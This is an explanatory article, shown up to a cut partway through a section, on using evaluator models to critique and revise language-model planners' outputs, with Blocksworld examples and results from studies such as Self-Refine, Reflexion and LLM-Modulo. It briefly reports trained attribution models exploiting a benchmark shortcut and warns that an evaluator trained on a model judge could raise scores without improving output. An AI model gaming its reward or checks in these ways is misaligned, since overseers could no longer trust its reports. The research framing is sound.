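# Using an Evaluator Model to Critique and Revise an AI Planner's Outputs

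## What are the planner, the evaluator and the revision loop?

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to turn a starting situation into a desired one, and a planner is the program that proposes it. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. For decades, planners were algorithms that searched through the possible actions in a precisely described world. Many are now large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write a plan in response to a written request. A language model will propose a plan for nearly any task a person can describe, from stacking crates to moving a company's database, but nothing guarantees that the plan will work.

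One common remedy is to add an evaluator, a model that judges the plan. It may return a verdict (valid or invalid), a numerical score, or a written critique that identifies particular errors. A reviser then uses the critique to rewrite the plan. The reviser is usually the planner itself, given a longer prompt. The revised plan goes back to the evaluator, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts a plan or the loop reaches a set limit. Each pass of evaluation and revision is a round, while steps are the actions in the plan, so a ten-step plan might go through three rounds. The evaluator is also called a critic, judge, reviewer or verifier. When one model is both planner and evaluator, the process is called self-critique.

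The evaluator can work from the plan's wording alone, or it can also use test feedback, which is information from running or simulating the plan, such as a failed test, an error message or the state the plan actually reached. For some problems, a person can write an exact checker, a program that correctly decides whether a plan meets its formal specification. VAL, a validation tool from 2004, does this for problems in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems to a computer. Most plans that people request from language models have no written formal specification for an exact checker to use, so the evaluator is often another language model.

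### A three-block example

A puzzle with three blocks can illustrate the planner, the evaluator and the revision loop. A red block stands on a table with a yellow block on top of it, and a blue block stands beside them. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. Researchers call this kind of puzzle Blocksworld. Gerald Sussman used this arrangement in the 1970s to show how planners went wrong when they tried to finish one part of a goal before starting the next.

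Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. In the version that Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues give their models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, picking up a block requires that the block is on the table and clear (nothing lies on top of it), and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block and is no longer empty, and the block is no longer on the table.

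Aiello and Georgievski give a general definition of a plan. A state *s* is a set of true facts. An action is applicable in *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*, and it produces a new state by adding some facts and deleting others. A sequence of actions is a plan for a goal *G* if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in *G*. Researchers working on language models use "plan" more loosely for any proposed sequence of actions, and call a sequence that meets this definition a correct or valid plan.

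Suppose the planner proposes four steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up blue | Blue is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | Yes |
| 2 | Stack blue on yellow | The hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Yes |
| 3 | Pick up red | Red is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | No: yellow is on top of red |
| 4 | Stack red on blue | The hand holds red; blue is clear | Not reached |

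The shortest correct plan has six steps: unstack yellow from red, put yellow down, pick up blue, stack blue on yellow, pick up red, stack red on blue. A plan can also fail even when every action is legal. If the hand unstacks yellow, puts it down, picks up red and stacks it on blue, the result meets only half the goal, and blue is now stuck under red.

An evaluator is right to reject the four-step plan, and its most useful critique would add that step 3 cannot happen because yellow is still on red. If it passes that plan, perhaps because the two stacking actions match the goal word for word, it commits a false acceptance, and the loop ends with a wrong plan. If it rejects the six-step plan, it commits a false rejection. Its critique might state that yellow covers red at step 5, even though step 1 already moved yellow. The reviser then receives a right plan and may turn it wrong, which is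 called damage. The purpose of revision is repair, which means turning a wrong plan right. If the planner and evaluator both tend to overlook covered blocks, they have a shared blind spot, which further rounds between them are unlikely to expose.

An evaluator can also reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) includes a session in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was both planner and evaluator for a four-block puzzle. The first plan failed because it tried to pick up the red block from under two others. GPT-4 correctly rejected the plan, but it blamed an earlier step and said the blue block was on top of the yellow one, where it had never been. It rejected the second plan for the right reason, then approved a third whose tower met only one of the goal's three conditions.

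### Why checking looked like the easy part

The case for adding an evaluator is that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. To check a plan, a program reads the first action, looks up its preconditions, updates the state and moves on to the next. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that, for a broad class of planning problems, this check takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a plan can be much harder, since even deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. As Aiello and Georgievski explain, this puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method is fast on every such problem.

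The blocks give a feel for the difference. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, but ten blocks can stand in about 59 million. A checker with a 30-step plan for ten blocks still makes 30 look-ups and one comparison with the goal. (Blocksworld happens to have a shortcut, which is to put every block on the table and build up from there. The complexity result is about the worst case, and Aiello and Georgievski warn that it may say very little about typical problems.)

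The same reasoning seemed to apply to language models. If checking is easier than planning, a model that cannot write a correct plan might still recognise a faulty one, and a few rounds of criticism should lead it to a correct plan. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this idea "verification asymmetry", a term it takes from Wei.

Stechly and colleagues reply that the observation is about algorithms and need not hold for a language model's judgements. A checking algorithm takes little computation because it is a particular procedure and the computer carries out every step. A language model asked to verify a plan may trace the state action by action, or it may simply write the sentence that usually follows a plan that looks like that one. They argue that, to the extent that the model is retrieving approximate matches from its training data, the computational complexity of the task should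 have little to do with how well the model performs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, add that if a model's training data contains correct solutions but few corrections, there is no prior reason to expect that its critiques will even be relevant.

Whatever one thinks of language models, this reply is right that a procedure can take little computation and still be done inaccurately. Long multiplication is a simple procedure, and people who attempt it in their heads still get it wrong. The premise about retrieval is weaker now, because the evidence for it came from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 freshly generated planning tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best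 conventional planner in the comparison, and it still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name. In half of the domains, the model could often recognise the familiar puzzle despite the random strings, so memory may have helped there, but its results barely dropped in most of the domains it did not recognise.

However, that is evidence about planning, and a model can improve at planning without becoming a better judge of plans. Most work on self-correction assumes that models verify better than they generate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites later studies in which this assumption proved fragile, and one in which models generated better than they verified. Whether a model checks a given kind of plan better than it writes one should therefore be measured case by case.

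### Where the loop came from

The loop in its present form dates from 2023. In March of that year, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a version in which a single model was given separate prompts to produce an output, criticise it and rewrite it. The critique had to name the phrase to change and propose the change. The loop ran for at most four rounds and stopped early if the critique contained a stop signal. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue and code optimisation. Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have accepted wrong answers to at least 19% of the problems.

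*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separates the roles. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into a short written lesson that the Actor reads before starting again from the beginning. In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. The lesson was to look for the lamp first, and the second attempt succeeded. The simulator reset the house between attempts, which few real settings allow. In their programming experiments, Shinn and colleagues preferred false rejections to false acceptances, because the reviser may notice that a complaint is mistaken and leave its work alone, but after a false acceptance it has no chance to fix the error. That preference makes sense only if the reviser can recognize a wrong critique and keep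 its work unchanged.

Both designs depended heavily on the model's own judgement when no outside signal was available. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had the model consult external tools before it wrote its critique, using a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for programs. Removing the tools mostly shrank the gains and sometimes turned them into losses. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one GPT-3.5 model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter, but fell from 70.1% to 68.3% without it.

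The LLM-Modulo proposal of Kambhampati and colleagues applies the same idea to planning more strictly. The language model only suggests candidate plans, and a bank of external critics tests them. Hard critics, such as VAL, judge correctness and should be sound, meaning they never pass a wrong plan. Soft critics judge style or a user's preferences, for example, and can be language models. A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it, so it is correct as long as the critics' description of the world is correct. If nobody has written down that the red block is too heavy for the hand, VAL will pass a plan that lifts it. The loop is also not guaranteed to find a plan, because the language model may never suggest a good one. Results from Corrêa and colleagues with newer models have overtaken the claim in the paper's title that LLMs can't plan, but the case for a sound checker doesn't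 depend on that claim. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

### Revision, selection and training

Writers use the same terms for several uses of an evaluator, which makes it hard to tell what critique contributes. In critique followed by revision, the next plan depends on what the evaluator wrote about the last one. For example, the evaluator writes that the yellow block is still on the red one, and the reviser adds a step to unstack them.

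Selection doesn't require the evaluator to send the planner a critique. The planner draws many plans from the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring plan is chosen; *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this as ranking *K* candidates from a fixed generator. In a close variant, Stechly and colleagues repeated an unchanged prompt until an exact checker accepted a plan. Selection alone can greatly increase the chance of success. If each draw has a 30% chance of being correct and the draws are independent, the chance that ten draws include at least one correct plan is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and an exact checker will find it. A revision loop that runs for ten rounds also gets ten attempts, so to show that its critiques help, an experimenter has to compare it with ten draws made without critiques and judged by the same checker. A comparison with a single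 draw can't separate the benefit of the critiques from the benefit of extra attempts.

Training a planner on an evaluator's scores uses them as a reward and adjusts the planner's weights so that high-scoring plans become more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes evaluators that produce a number for ranking from evaluators that write out a judgement or supply a reward signal. Self-Refine involves no such training, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the methods that use extra computation when the model is in use. Reflexion also changes only the text in the prompt between attempts, although its subtitle contains the words "reinforcement learning". The difference between revision and training matters most when the evaluator is wrong. In a revision loop, an evaluator that passes plans with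 covered blocks spoils one answer at a time, whereas training on its scores can teach the planner to produce such plans more often.

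## How does a test result become a critique and a revised plan?

A revision loop is a short procedure, and it runs the same way for a block puzzle as for a software project:

```
plan = planner(task)
rounds = 0
repeat:
    result = test(plan)
    verdict, critique = evaluator(task, plan, result)
    if verdict is "accept": return plan
    if rounds = limit: stop and report failure
    plan = reviser(task, plan, result, critique)
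    rounds = rounds + 1
```

The test may be a simulator or a set of software tests. If the plan can't be tested, the result is empty. The loop checks its limit right after an evaluation, because stopping after a revision would return a plan that the evaluator had not evaluated.

### Two rounds with three blocks

Suppose the planner again proposes the faulty four-step plan for the three-block puzzle: pick up blue, stack it on yellow, pick up red, and stack it on blue.

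In round 1, a simulator carries out the first two steps and stops at step 3 because red is not clear. For this kind of failure, the plan validator VAL produces a message in a set form that identifies the action with the unsatisfied precondition and adds some repair advice, as the prompts in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) show. The evaluator turns the message into a critique: red cannot move at step 3 because yellow is on it, so yellow must come off first. The reviser follows this literally and inserts two steps just before step 3 to unstack yellow from red and put it on the table.

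In round 2, the simulator stops at step 3 again, because that step now tries to unstack yellow while blue is on top of it. This time the evaluator considers earlier steps and writes that yellow has to reach the table before anything goes on top of it. The reviser moves the two new steps to the front, which produces the correct six-step plan. The simulator runs it to the end, the final state contains both goal facts, and the evaluator accepts the plan.

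Both times, the simulator correctly identified where the plan failed. But the planner had made its mistake earlier, when it reached for blue before moving yellow, and the first critique did not mention that.

### What the evaluator can see

| Evaluator's input | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan text alone | Contradictions and steps in an impossible order | Anything that depends on facts outside the text |
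| Predicted outcome | Bad consequences, if the prediction is right | Effects that the predicting model overlooks |
| Simulator trace | The first illegal action and the state reached | Facts and requirements missing from the simulator |
| Unit tests | Wrong behaviour in the tested cases | Wrong behaviour in all other cases |
| Running program | Crashes, delays and faults between parts | Faults in features that the evaluator never tries |

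An evaluator can find some errors with certainty from the text alone. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a planning system for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as trucks, cranes and drones. A language model writes a task plan and, separately, a list of formal requirements on the order and timing of the tasks. An algorithm compares the two. In one mission, two trucks had to drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart, after which a robot arm would unload them. The first plan had the arm start unloading as the trucks set off. The algorithm detected this error from the order of events, and the paper proves that every contradiction the algorithm reports is real. But the algorithm returns "unknown" for anything that depends on positions or elapsed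 time, so it could not detect that the trucks' routes crossed.

A second tool, which searches for actual movements that satisfy the plan, found that the trucks would reach the crossing at the same moment. The language model responded by sending one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which was too long to meet the deadline at one metre per second. The next revision gave each truck a 20-metre route and had them use the shared stretch of road at different times, and the tool accepted it.

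Even this tool can accept a plan that the user would reject. After a collision report, the language models sometimes made the trucks drive one after the other, which is safe and feasible, but the user had asked them to move in parallel. In 140 runs with GPT-5, the tool accepted 128 final plans, five of which did not carry out the mission as the user worded it.

Where no simulator exists, a language model can predict the outcome instead. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Planning*, measured how well this works on railway puzzles, in which a model lays all the track in advance and a simulator then moves every car at once. They gave GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's smaller current models, a correct layout in text form and asked for the state of the board after 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. It got all four right in 91.3% of cases, but in only 70.2% when given the layout as an image. On 22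 puzzles they also changed a single cell some distance from a car's start. Accuracy on the text version was 92.4% when the change did not affect the car's path and 78.8% when it did. This drop matters for a revision loop because the evaluator has to judge the distant effects of a small edit after each revision.

Unit tests are exact but cover only the cases someone thought to include. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave a repair loop one visible test for each of 15 short programming problems. All 15 first answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passed that test, so the loop made no revisions, although one program failed the full hidden test suite. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests whose output guides the repair from tests that graders hold back for the final mark.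 Two systems can therefore share a benchmark and a final test suite but have very different information during repair.

An evaluator with access to the running program can check more than a fixed list of tests covers, as in Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator system for software.

### What the evaluator returns and what the reviser does

A pass/fail result shows only whether something is wrong with the plan. A numeric score also lets the reviser rank two plans, but it doesn't show where to edit. More detailed feedback can identify the first failing step, explain why it failed, or propose a fix. But the more detail the evaluator gives, the more of it can be wrong.

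Many evaluators combine several kinds of feedback. The evaluator in *ExecuCritic* (2026) writes a critique of a program and adds a score between 0 and 1. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prompts its evaluator to write an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but not to give direct solutions. In *FLARE* (2026), the reviser receives the input on which its program failed, the expected and actual outputs, the error message and, optionally, a line of code that a diagnostic model flags as suspicious.

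The reviser can patch one step, rewrite the whole plan or start again from the original request. It can also refer back to its failed attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) keeps every earlier program and error message in the conversation so that the model can learn from them.

Models do not always use that history well. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied revisions of text under checkable constraints, such as an exact length. Depending on the type of constraint, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated a complete earlier output. In the exact-length tasks, runs that had repeated themselves more by the fourth revision were less likely to succeed in the next four. Other revisions change the wrong part of the answer. In one case from *Seq@K* (2026), a model kept replacing the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions,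 although the feedback had never questioned that choice. The same criterion failed on all five attempts.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether small code models benefit from seeing their failed programs. In some runs the model saw its failed program with real test feedback, in others it saw the program with placebo feedback, and in a third group it wrote a new program from the original prompt. Real feedback beat the placebo by at most 2.6 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant at any model size. Seeing the failed program with placebo feedback was worse than starting over by 6.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, starting over did about as well as the best alternative. These models are very small by current standards, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found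 that the choice between repairing a program and starting over depends on the model, so a designer has to test both on the model in use.

### How much the content of the feedback matters

In October 2026, Dai, Wang and colleagues tested what a critique adds by keeping the loop fixed and varying only what the reviser read. They ran each model 20 times in each of seven settings. One version of their system returned full reports, which identified the violated requirement and the tasks involved. Another replaced every report with a message that an error had occurred. A third kept the early consistency check but stopped as soon as the search for movements failed.

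| Success rate | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning after a failed search | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Replanning, told only of an error | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Replanning with full reports | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 gained 24 points more with full reports than with the bare message. DeepSeek's model gained only 11 points from the fuller reports, and most of its improvement came from the chance to try again. These are averages, and the benefit varied widely between settings. In the setting with the trucks and the robot arm, Qwen's model succeeded in 95% of runs with full reports and in none with the bare message. In one of the two household settings, it succeeded in every run with either kind of feedback. Detail seems to matter most when the model is unlikely to guess the obstacle, such as two routes that cross at the wrong moment.

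Ray and Goyal used finer levels of detail in their feedback. Their models planned short sequences of commands in 50 text-based games and had four attempts at each. In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The feedback could give only the invalid command's position, the position and the command itself, or both of these and up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point.

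| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% solved | 16% solved |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands, and whether the feedback was prose or structured made almost no difference. But such a list helps more in these games than it would in most tasks, because each game needed only two correct steps, and in the spork example the list included the winning command. Few evaluators can list every sensible next action in a real project.

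Detailed feedback helped much less on the railway puzzles of Li and colleagues, which are a harder case. GPT-6.1 Terra solved 36.1% of 180 puzzles within five attempts when it learned only that each layout had failed. It solved 35.4% when it also learned the type and location of the error, and 39.6% when it saw three images of the failed run. Five fresh attempts with no feedback solved 36.5%. When Li and colleagues gave each method the same limit of 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and image feedback solved 39.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

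The model did use the images, removing the reported fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else, as in round 1 of the block example. The reported cell often failed because the routes did not fit together, so a local fix moved the conflict to another part of the board. Li and colleagues compared revisions with fresh attempts for only one model. The strongest model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, went on to solve 58 of the 139 hard puzzles it had first failed, but they did not make that comparison for it.

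In both the text games and the railway puzzles, telling the planner only where an error occurred helped little. The most helpful feedback narrowed the options for the next plan, either by listing the valid moves or by identifying two tasks that could not happen together.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a repair. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs of AI agents on computer desktops and in simulated homes, and people checked what had gone wrong in each. Five models then received the correct diagnosis and resumed the tasks from just before the decisive error. They succeeded 30.9% of the time when they knew the location and type of the error, and 31.9% when they also had the supporting evidence and an account of how the error had spread. One model, told that it had wrongly chosen a plate instead of a plum, moved the plate again. Another corrected its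 search for a can and found it, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. Zhao and colleagues did not run the models without a diagnosis, so we cannot tell how much the diagnosis added to a second try.

Asking a model to revise an answer may improve it a little, whatever the critique contains. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the value of the critique. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model revised the same set of first drafts, which averaged 72.33 points on a writing benchmark. The average rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique written for a different draft, and 2.78 with a critique written for the draft being revised. This is clear evidence that the larger gain came from the critique's specific content, at least for writing. The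 benchmark's scores are a model's ratings of prose, so the result does not establish that critiques written for a particular plan make it correct.

### Finding the step to blame

If a critique's content matters, the evaluator has to find the right error to write about. For a formally specified plan, the obvious candidate is the first illegal action. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) uses *s*ᵢ for the state just before action *a*ᵢ and *A*(*s*ᵢ) for the set of actions possible in that state. The first failing step is then the smallest *i* for which *a*ᵢ is not in *A*(*s*ᵢ). Later errors are hard to interpret because an impossible action has no defined result. For example, if the plan has the hand pick up a block with another block on top of it, the positions of the blocks afterward are undefined.

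Kumar and Cohen used test results to improve a planner's prompt in advance. A model attempted practice problems, and a program found the first failing step of each attempt. For each of those steps, they added a one-line example with the correct answer to the prompt. The planner could then use the finished prompt on new problems without an evaluator. With examples from 60 practice problems, DeepSeek V3's success rate on five-block puzzles rose from 48% to 66%.

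The same study also compared ways of choosing which errors to correct, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 mazes. Correcting the first error led to 57% success when the prompt included a map and 30% when it did not. Correcting the last error led to 46% and 18%. Correcting every error led to 56% and 28%, so the main reason to correct only the first is that later corrections add length but little else. Examples of randomly chosen correct steps led to a surprisingly high 51% success with the map, but only 8% without it.

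The corrections did not have to be perfect. When Kumar and Cohen corrupted half of them at random, success with the map fell from 55% to 35% in a separate run. Success was also 35% with corrections written by a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all of these tests, an exact simulator still found the failing step, so the results apply only to cases where the advice is unreliable but targets the right step.

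The first illegal action also isn't always the first mistake, as the blocks example showed. In one run that Zhao and colleagues studied, an agent misread a grade B as an A at step 26 of a reimbursement task. The error had no visible effect until step 75, when the agent applied the full allowance instead of 80% of it. Every action along the way was legal. To find such an error, an evaluator has to work back from the bad result to the decision that caused it.

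Language models are not yet good at finding the step that caused a failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave three models 311 runs of a game-playing agent, each with 30 steps and one inserted error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 picked the right step in 56% to 59% of runs. On another benchmark, the search method in *FALAT* (2026) found the decisive step in 46.0% of computer-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, outperforming the competing methods. Most of this research assumes that each failure has one decisive error, but *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that small errors may in practice accumulate into a large one.

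Xu and Gao found much higher scores, from 99.7% to 100%, in models trained on the benchmark's own answers. But these models had learned to find where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was almost always right after the faulty step because of how the errors were inserted. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained models' scores fell by at most 9.

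### Training an evaluator to write useful critiques

The reward determines what an evaluator learns. The simplest option is to reward correct verdicts. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a critique a reward of 1 if its verdict on a program matches the true label, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an evaluator that rejects the four-step block plan earns full reward even if it blames the wrong step.

A trainer can instead have a judge rate the critique itself, or reward the critique according to how good the revised answer is. Kim and colleagues object to the first method because an accurate critique may still require something the reviser cannot do. They object to the second because a capable reviser may improve its answer without following the critique, which is then rewarded for an improvement it did not cause. In their preliminary experiment, a judge rated critiques from larger evaluators more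 highly, but the revisions were hardly any better on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser did improve the revisions.

Their alternative, published in August 2026, scores the whole exchange. A judge model reads the instruction, first draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, whether that aspect of the draft improved, and whether the result still follows the instruction. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is the evaluator's reward.

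In training, the evaluator writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same reviser produces a revision from each. Because the draft and the reviser stay the same, differences in score mostly reflect the critiques. Each critique's advantage is its score *r*ᵢ minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the four exchanges score 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes critiques like the first more likely and those like the last two less likely.

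The reviser, which also writes the first drafts, then learns from the evaluator. A separate judge, which does not see the critiques, picks out revisions that improve on the original drafts, and training makes the model more likely to write first drafts like those revisions. The model's weaknesses change as a result, so Kim and colleagues train the evaluator again on the new drafts and repeat the cycle three times. They therefore describe the two models as co-evolving. ExecuCritic applies a similar idea to software, training its evaluator on programs from the current version of the coder.

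Before the writer was trained, critiques from an evaluator trained on the whole exchange improved its drafts by 2.78 points. The improvement was 2.11 points when the evaluator was rewarded only for the quality of the revision, and 1.90 when it was rewarded only for the quality of the critique. An untrained evaluator about 15 times larger improved drafts by 1.49 points. Training the writer on the resulting revisions raised the score of its first drafts from 72.33 to 75.96. With three co-evolving cycles and the same total number of training examples, they scored 76.72. That difference is small on this scale, but in a blind comparison of 50 pairs, human readers preferred the co-evolved model's text 36 times and the other model's 5 times.

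The evaluator also worked best with the model it had trained alongside. When Kim and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter writer with its own evaluator, the writer gained 3.63 points. It gained 2.75 with an evaluator trained for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.29 with one trained for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A team that replaces its planner may therefore need to retrain its evaluator too.

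No one has an exact checker for good writing, so the reward in these experiments was always another model's judgment. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, chose the same best critique out of four as the judge for 89.5% of prompts, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the results. This agreement does not rule out preferences that both models share, and an evaluator trained on such a reward could learn to raise scores without improving the output. For plans with a formal specification, a trainer could use an exact checker to test whether a critique led to a repair, and use the judge only to assess whether the reviser followed the critique.

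## Does critique make plans more correct when an exact checker can grade them?

Formal planning problems give the clearest test of a revision loop because an exact checker such as VAL, rather than a model, can grade the final plans. In some experiments, a language model does all the evaluating and VAL only grades the final plans. In others, VAL is itself the evaluator, so the loop never accepts a wrong plan. The difference between the two results shows how much correctness is lost by relying on a model's judgement.

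### GPT-4 as its own critic

Early results were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati used GPT-4 as both planner and evaluator on 100 Blocksworld problems. The planner's prompt contained the rules and one solved example. The evaluator's prompt contained the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and the evaluator could write its critique in any form. The loop stopped when the evaluator accepted a plan or after 15 rounds.

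GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and 55 with self-critique. With VAL as the evaluator, it solved 88. (The follow-up by Stechly and colleagues gives 87% for the same comparison.)

False acceptances explain most of that gap. In the self-critique runs, 45 of the 100 final plans were wrong, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those. It had accepted 92 plans in total, so about 41% of its approvals were mistaken.

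GPT-4's false acceptance rate of 38 in 45 is high partly because of how the loop stops. The loop continues until GPT-4 accepts a plan, so nearly every final plan is one that it accepted. When Stechly and colleagues tested its judgement separately on 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 accepted only 19% of the wrong ones and rejected 15% of the right ones. An evaluator with those error rates catches most wrong plans, but the planner keeps proposing more, and a single false acceptance ends the loop.

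On other problems GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its meaningful words replaced, so that an action might be called "feast" or "succumb". GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, and self-critique reduced its accuracy from 4% to zero. In graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, and accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. The loop discarded correct answers and was left with worse ones when it ran out of rounds. GPT-4 evidently did not ignore enough of the mistaken complaints, although Shinn and colleagues had thought that a reviser could ignore them.

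### How much of the gain came from trying again

Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that the extra attempts might explain part of the rise from 40% to 55%. Stechly and colleagues tested this by still using VAL to check the plans but changing what GPT-4 received after each failure. In one version, it received only the original prompt again.

| What GPT-4 read after a failed plan | Judge | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
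|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | None | 40% | 4% |
| Its own critique | GPT-4 | 55% | 0% |
| Past plans, told only that they were wrong | VAL | 60% | 10% |
| Past plans and the first error in each | VAL | 87% | 8% |
| Past plans and every error in each | VAL | 83% | 6% |
| Original prompt only, up to 15 attempts | VAL | 68% | 9% |
| Original prompt only, up to 25 attempts | VAL | 72% | 14% |

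Fresh attempts alone raised Blocksworld accuracy from 40% to 68%, a gain of 28 points, compared with 47 points for VAL's most useful feedback. They also used far fewer tokens, because the prompt did not grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker. In Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, fresh attempts did about as well as any kind of feedback, which supports this conclusion.

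In ordinary Blocksworld, though, their conclusion is too strong. The difference between 87% and 68% on 100 problems is unlikely to be due to chance, so the content of VAL's messages must have helped. Telling GPT-4 only that its past plans were wrong worked no better than starting over.

If every fresh attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would include a correct plan more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁵). The actual figure was 68%, because GPT-4 kept failing on some problems. An experimenter therefore has to run the extra attempts to measure their benefit, since it can't be calculated from the success rate of one attempt.

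Extra attempts also helped little without a good judge. When GPT-4 answered each problem 15 times and the most common answer was used, accuracy was 42%, barely above the 40% for a single attempt.

### Asking the model to check every action

Two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported a very different result for self-critique in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and evaluator. The paper dates from December 2025 but used models from October 2024. VAL graded the final plans but was not used in the critique loop.

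The planner's prompt contained the problem in PDDL and 16 solved examples. The evaluator's prompt contained the domain definition, which lists the preconditions and effects of every action. For each action in the plan, the evaluator had to look up the preconditions, check that they held, and write out the resulting state. If it rejected the plan, the plan and the critique went into the planner's next prompt. This process could run for up to ten rounds.

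Stechly and colleagues object that a language model may not carry out a checking procedure. This prompt partly answers them by having the model write out each check. On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model evaluated each plan five times and the majority verdict was used. With VAL checking the plans, accuracy was 91.5%, which is within the margin of error of the voting result.

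The paper includes a five-block session in which the evaluator checked four plans. The first plan tried to pick up a block with two others stacked on it, and the evaluator found the error at step 9. The second tried to lift the middle block while the top block was still on it. The third fixed this, but then tried to pick up a block from the table when it was on another block. The fourth was correct, although its last two steps lifted that same block and put it back. The evaluator's notes on the fourth plan listed one block as both clear and not clear. This did no harm here, but it shows that a model can follow the checking procedure and still record the state of the blocks incorrectly.

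The improvement was smaller on most of the harder sets. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot has to find keys and move between rooms. The last column below is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL, both measured without voting.

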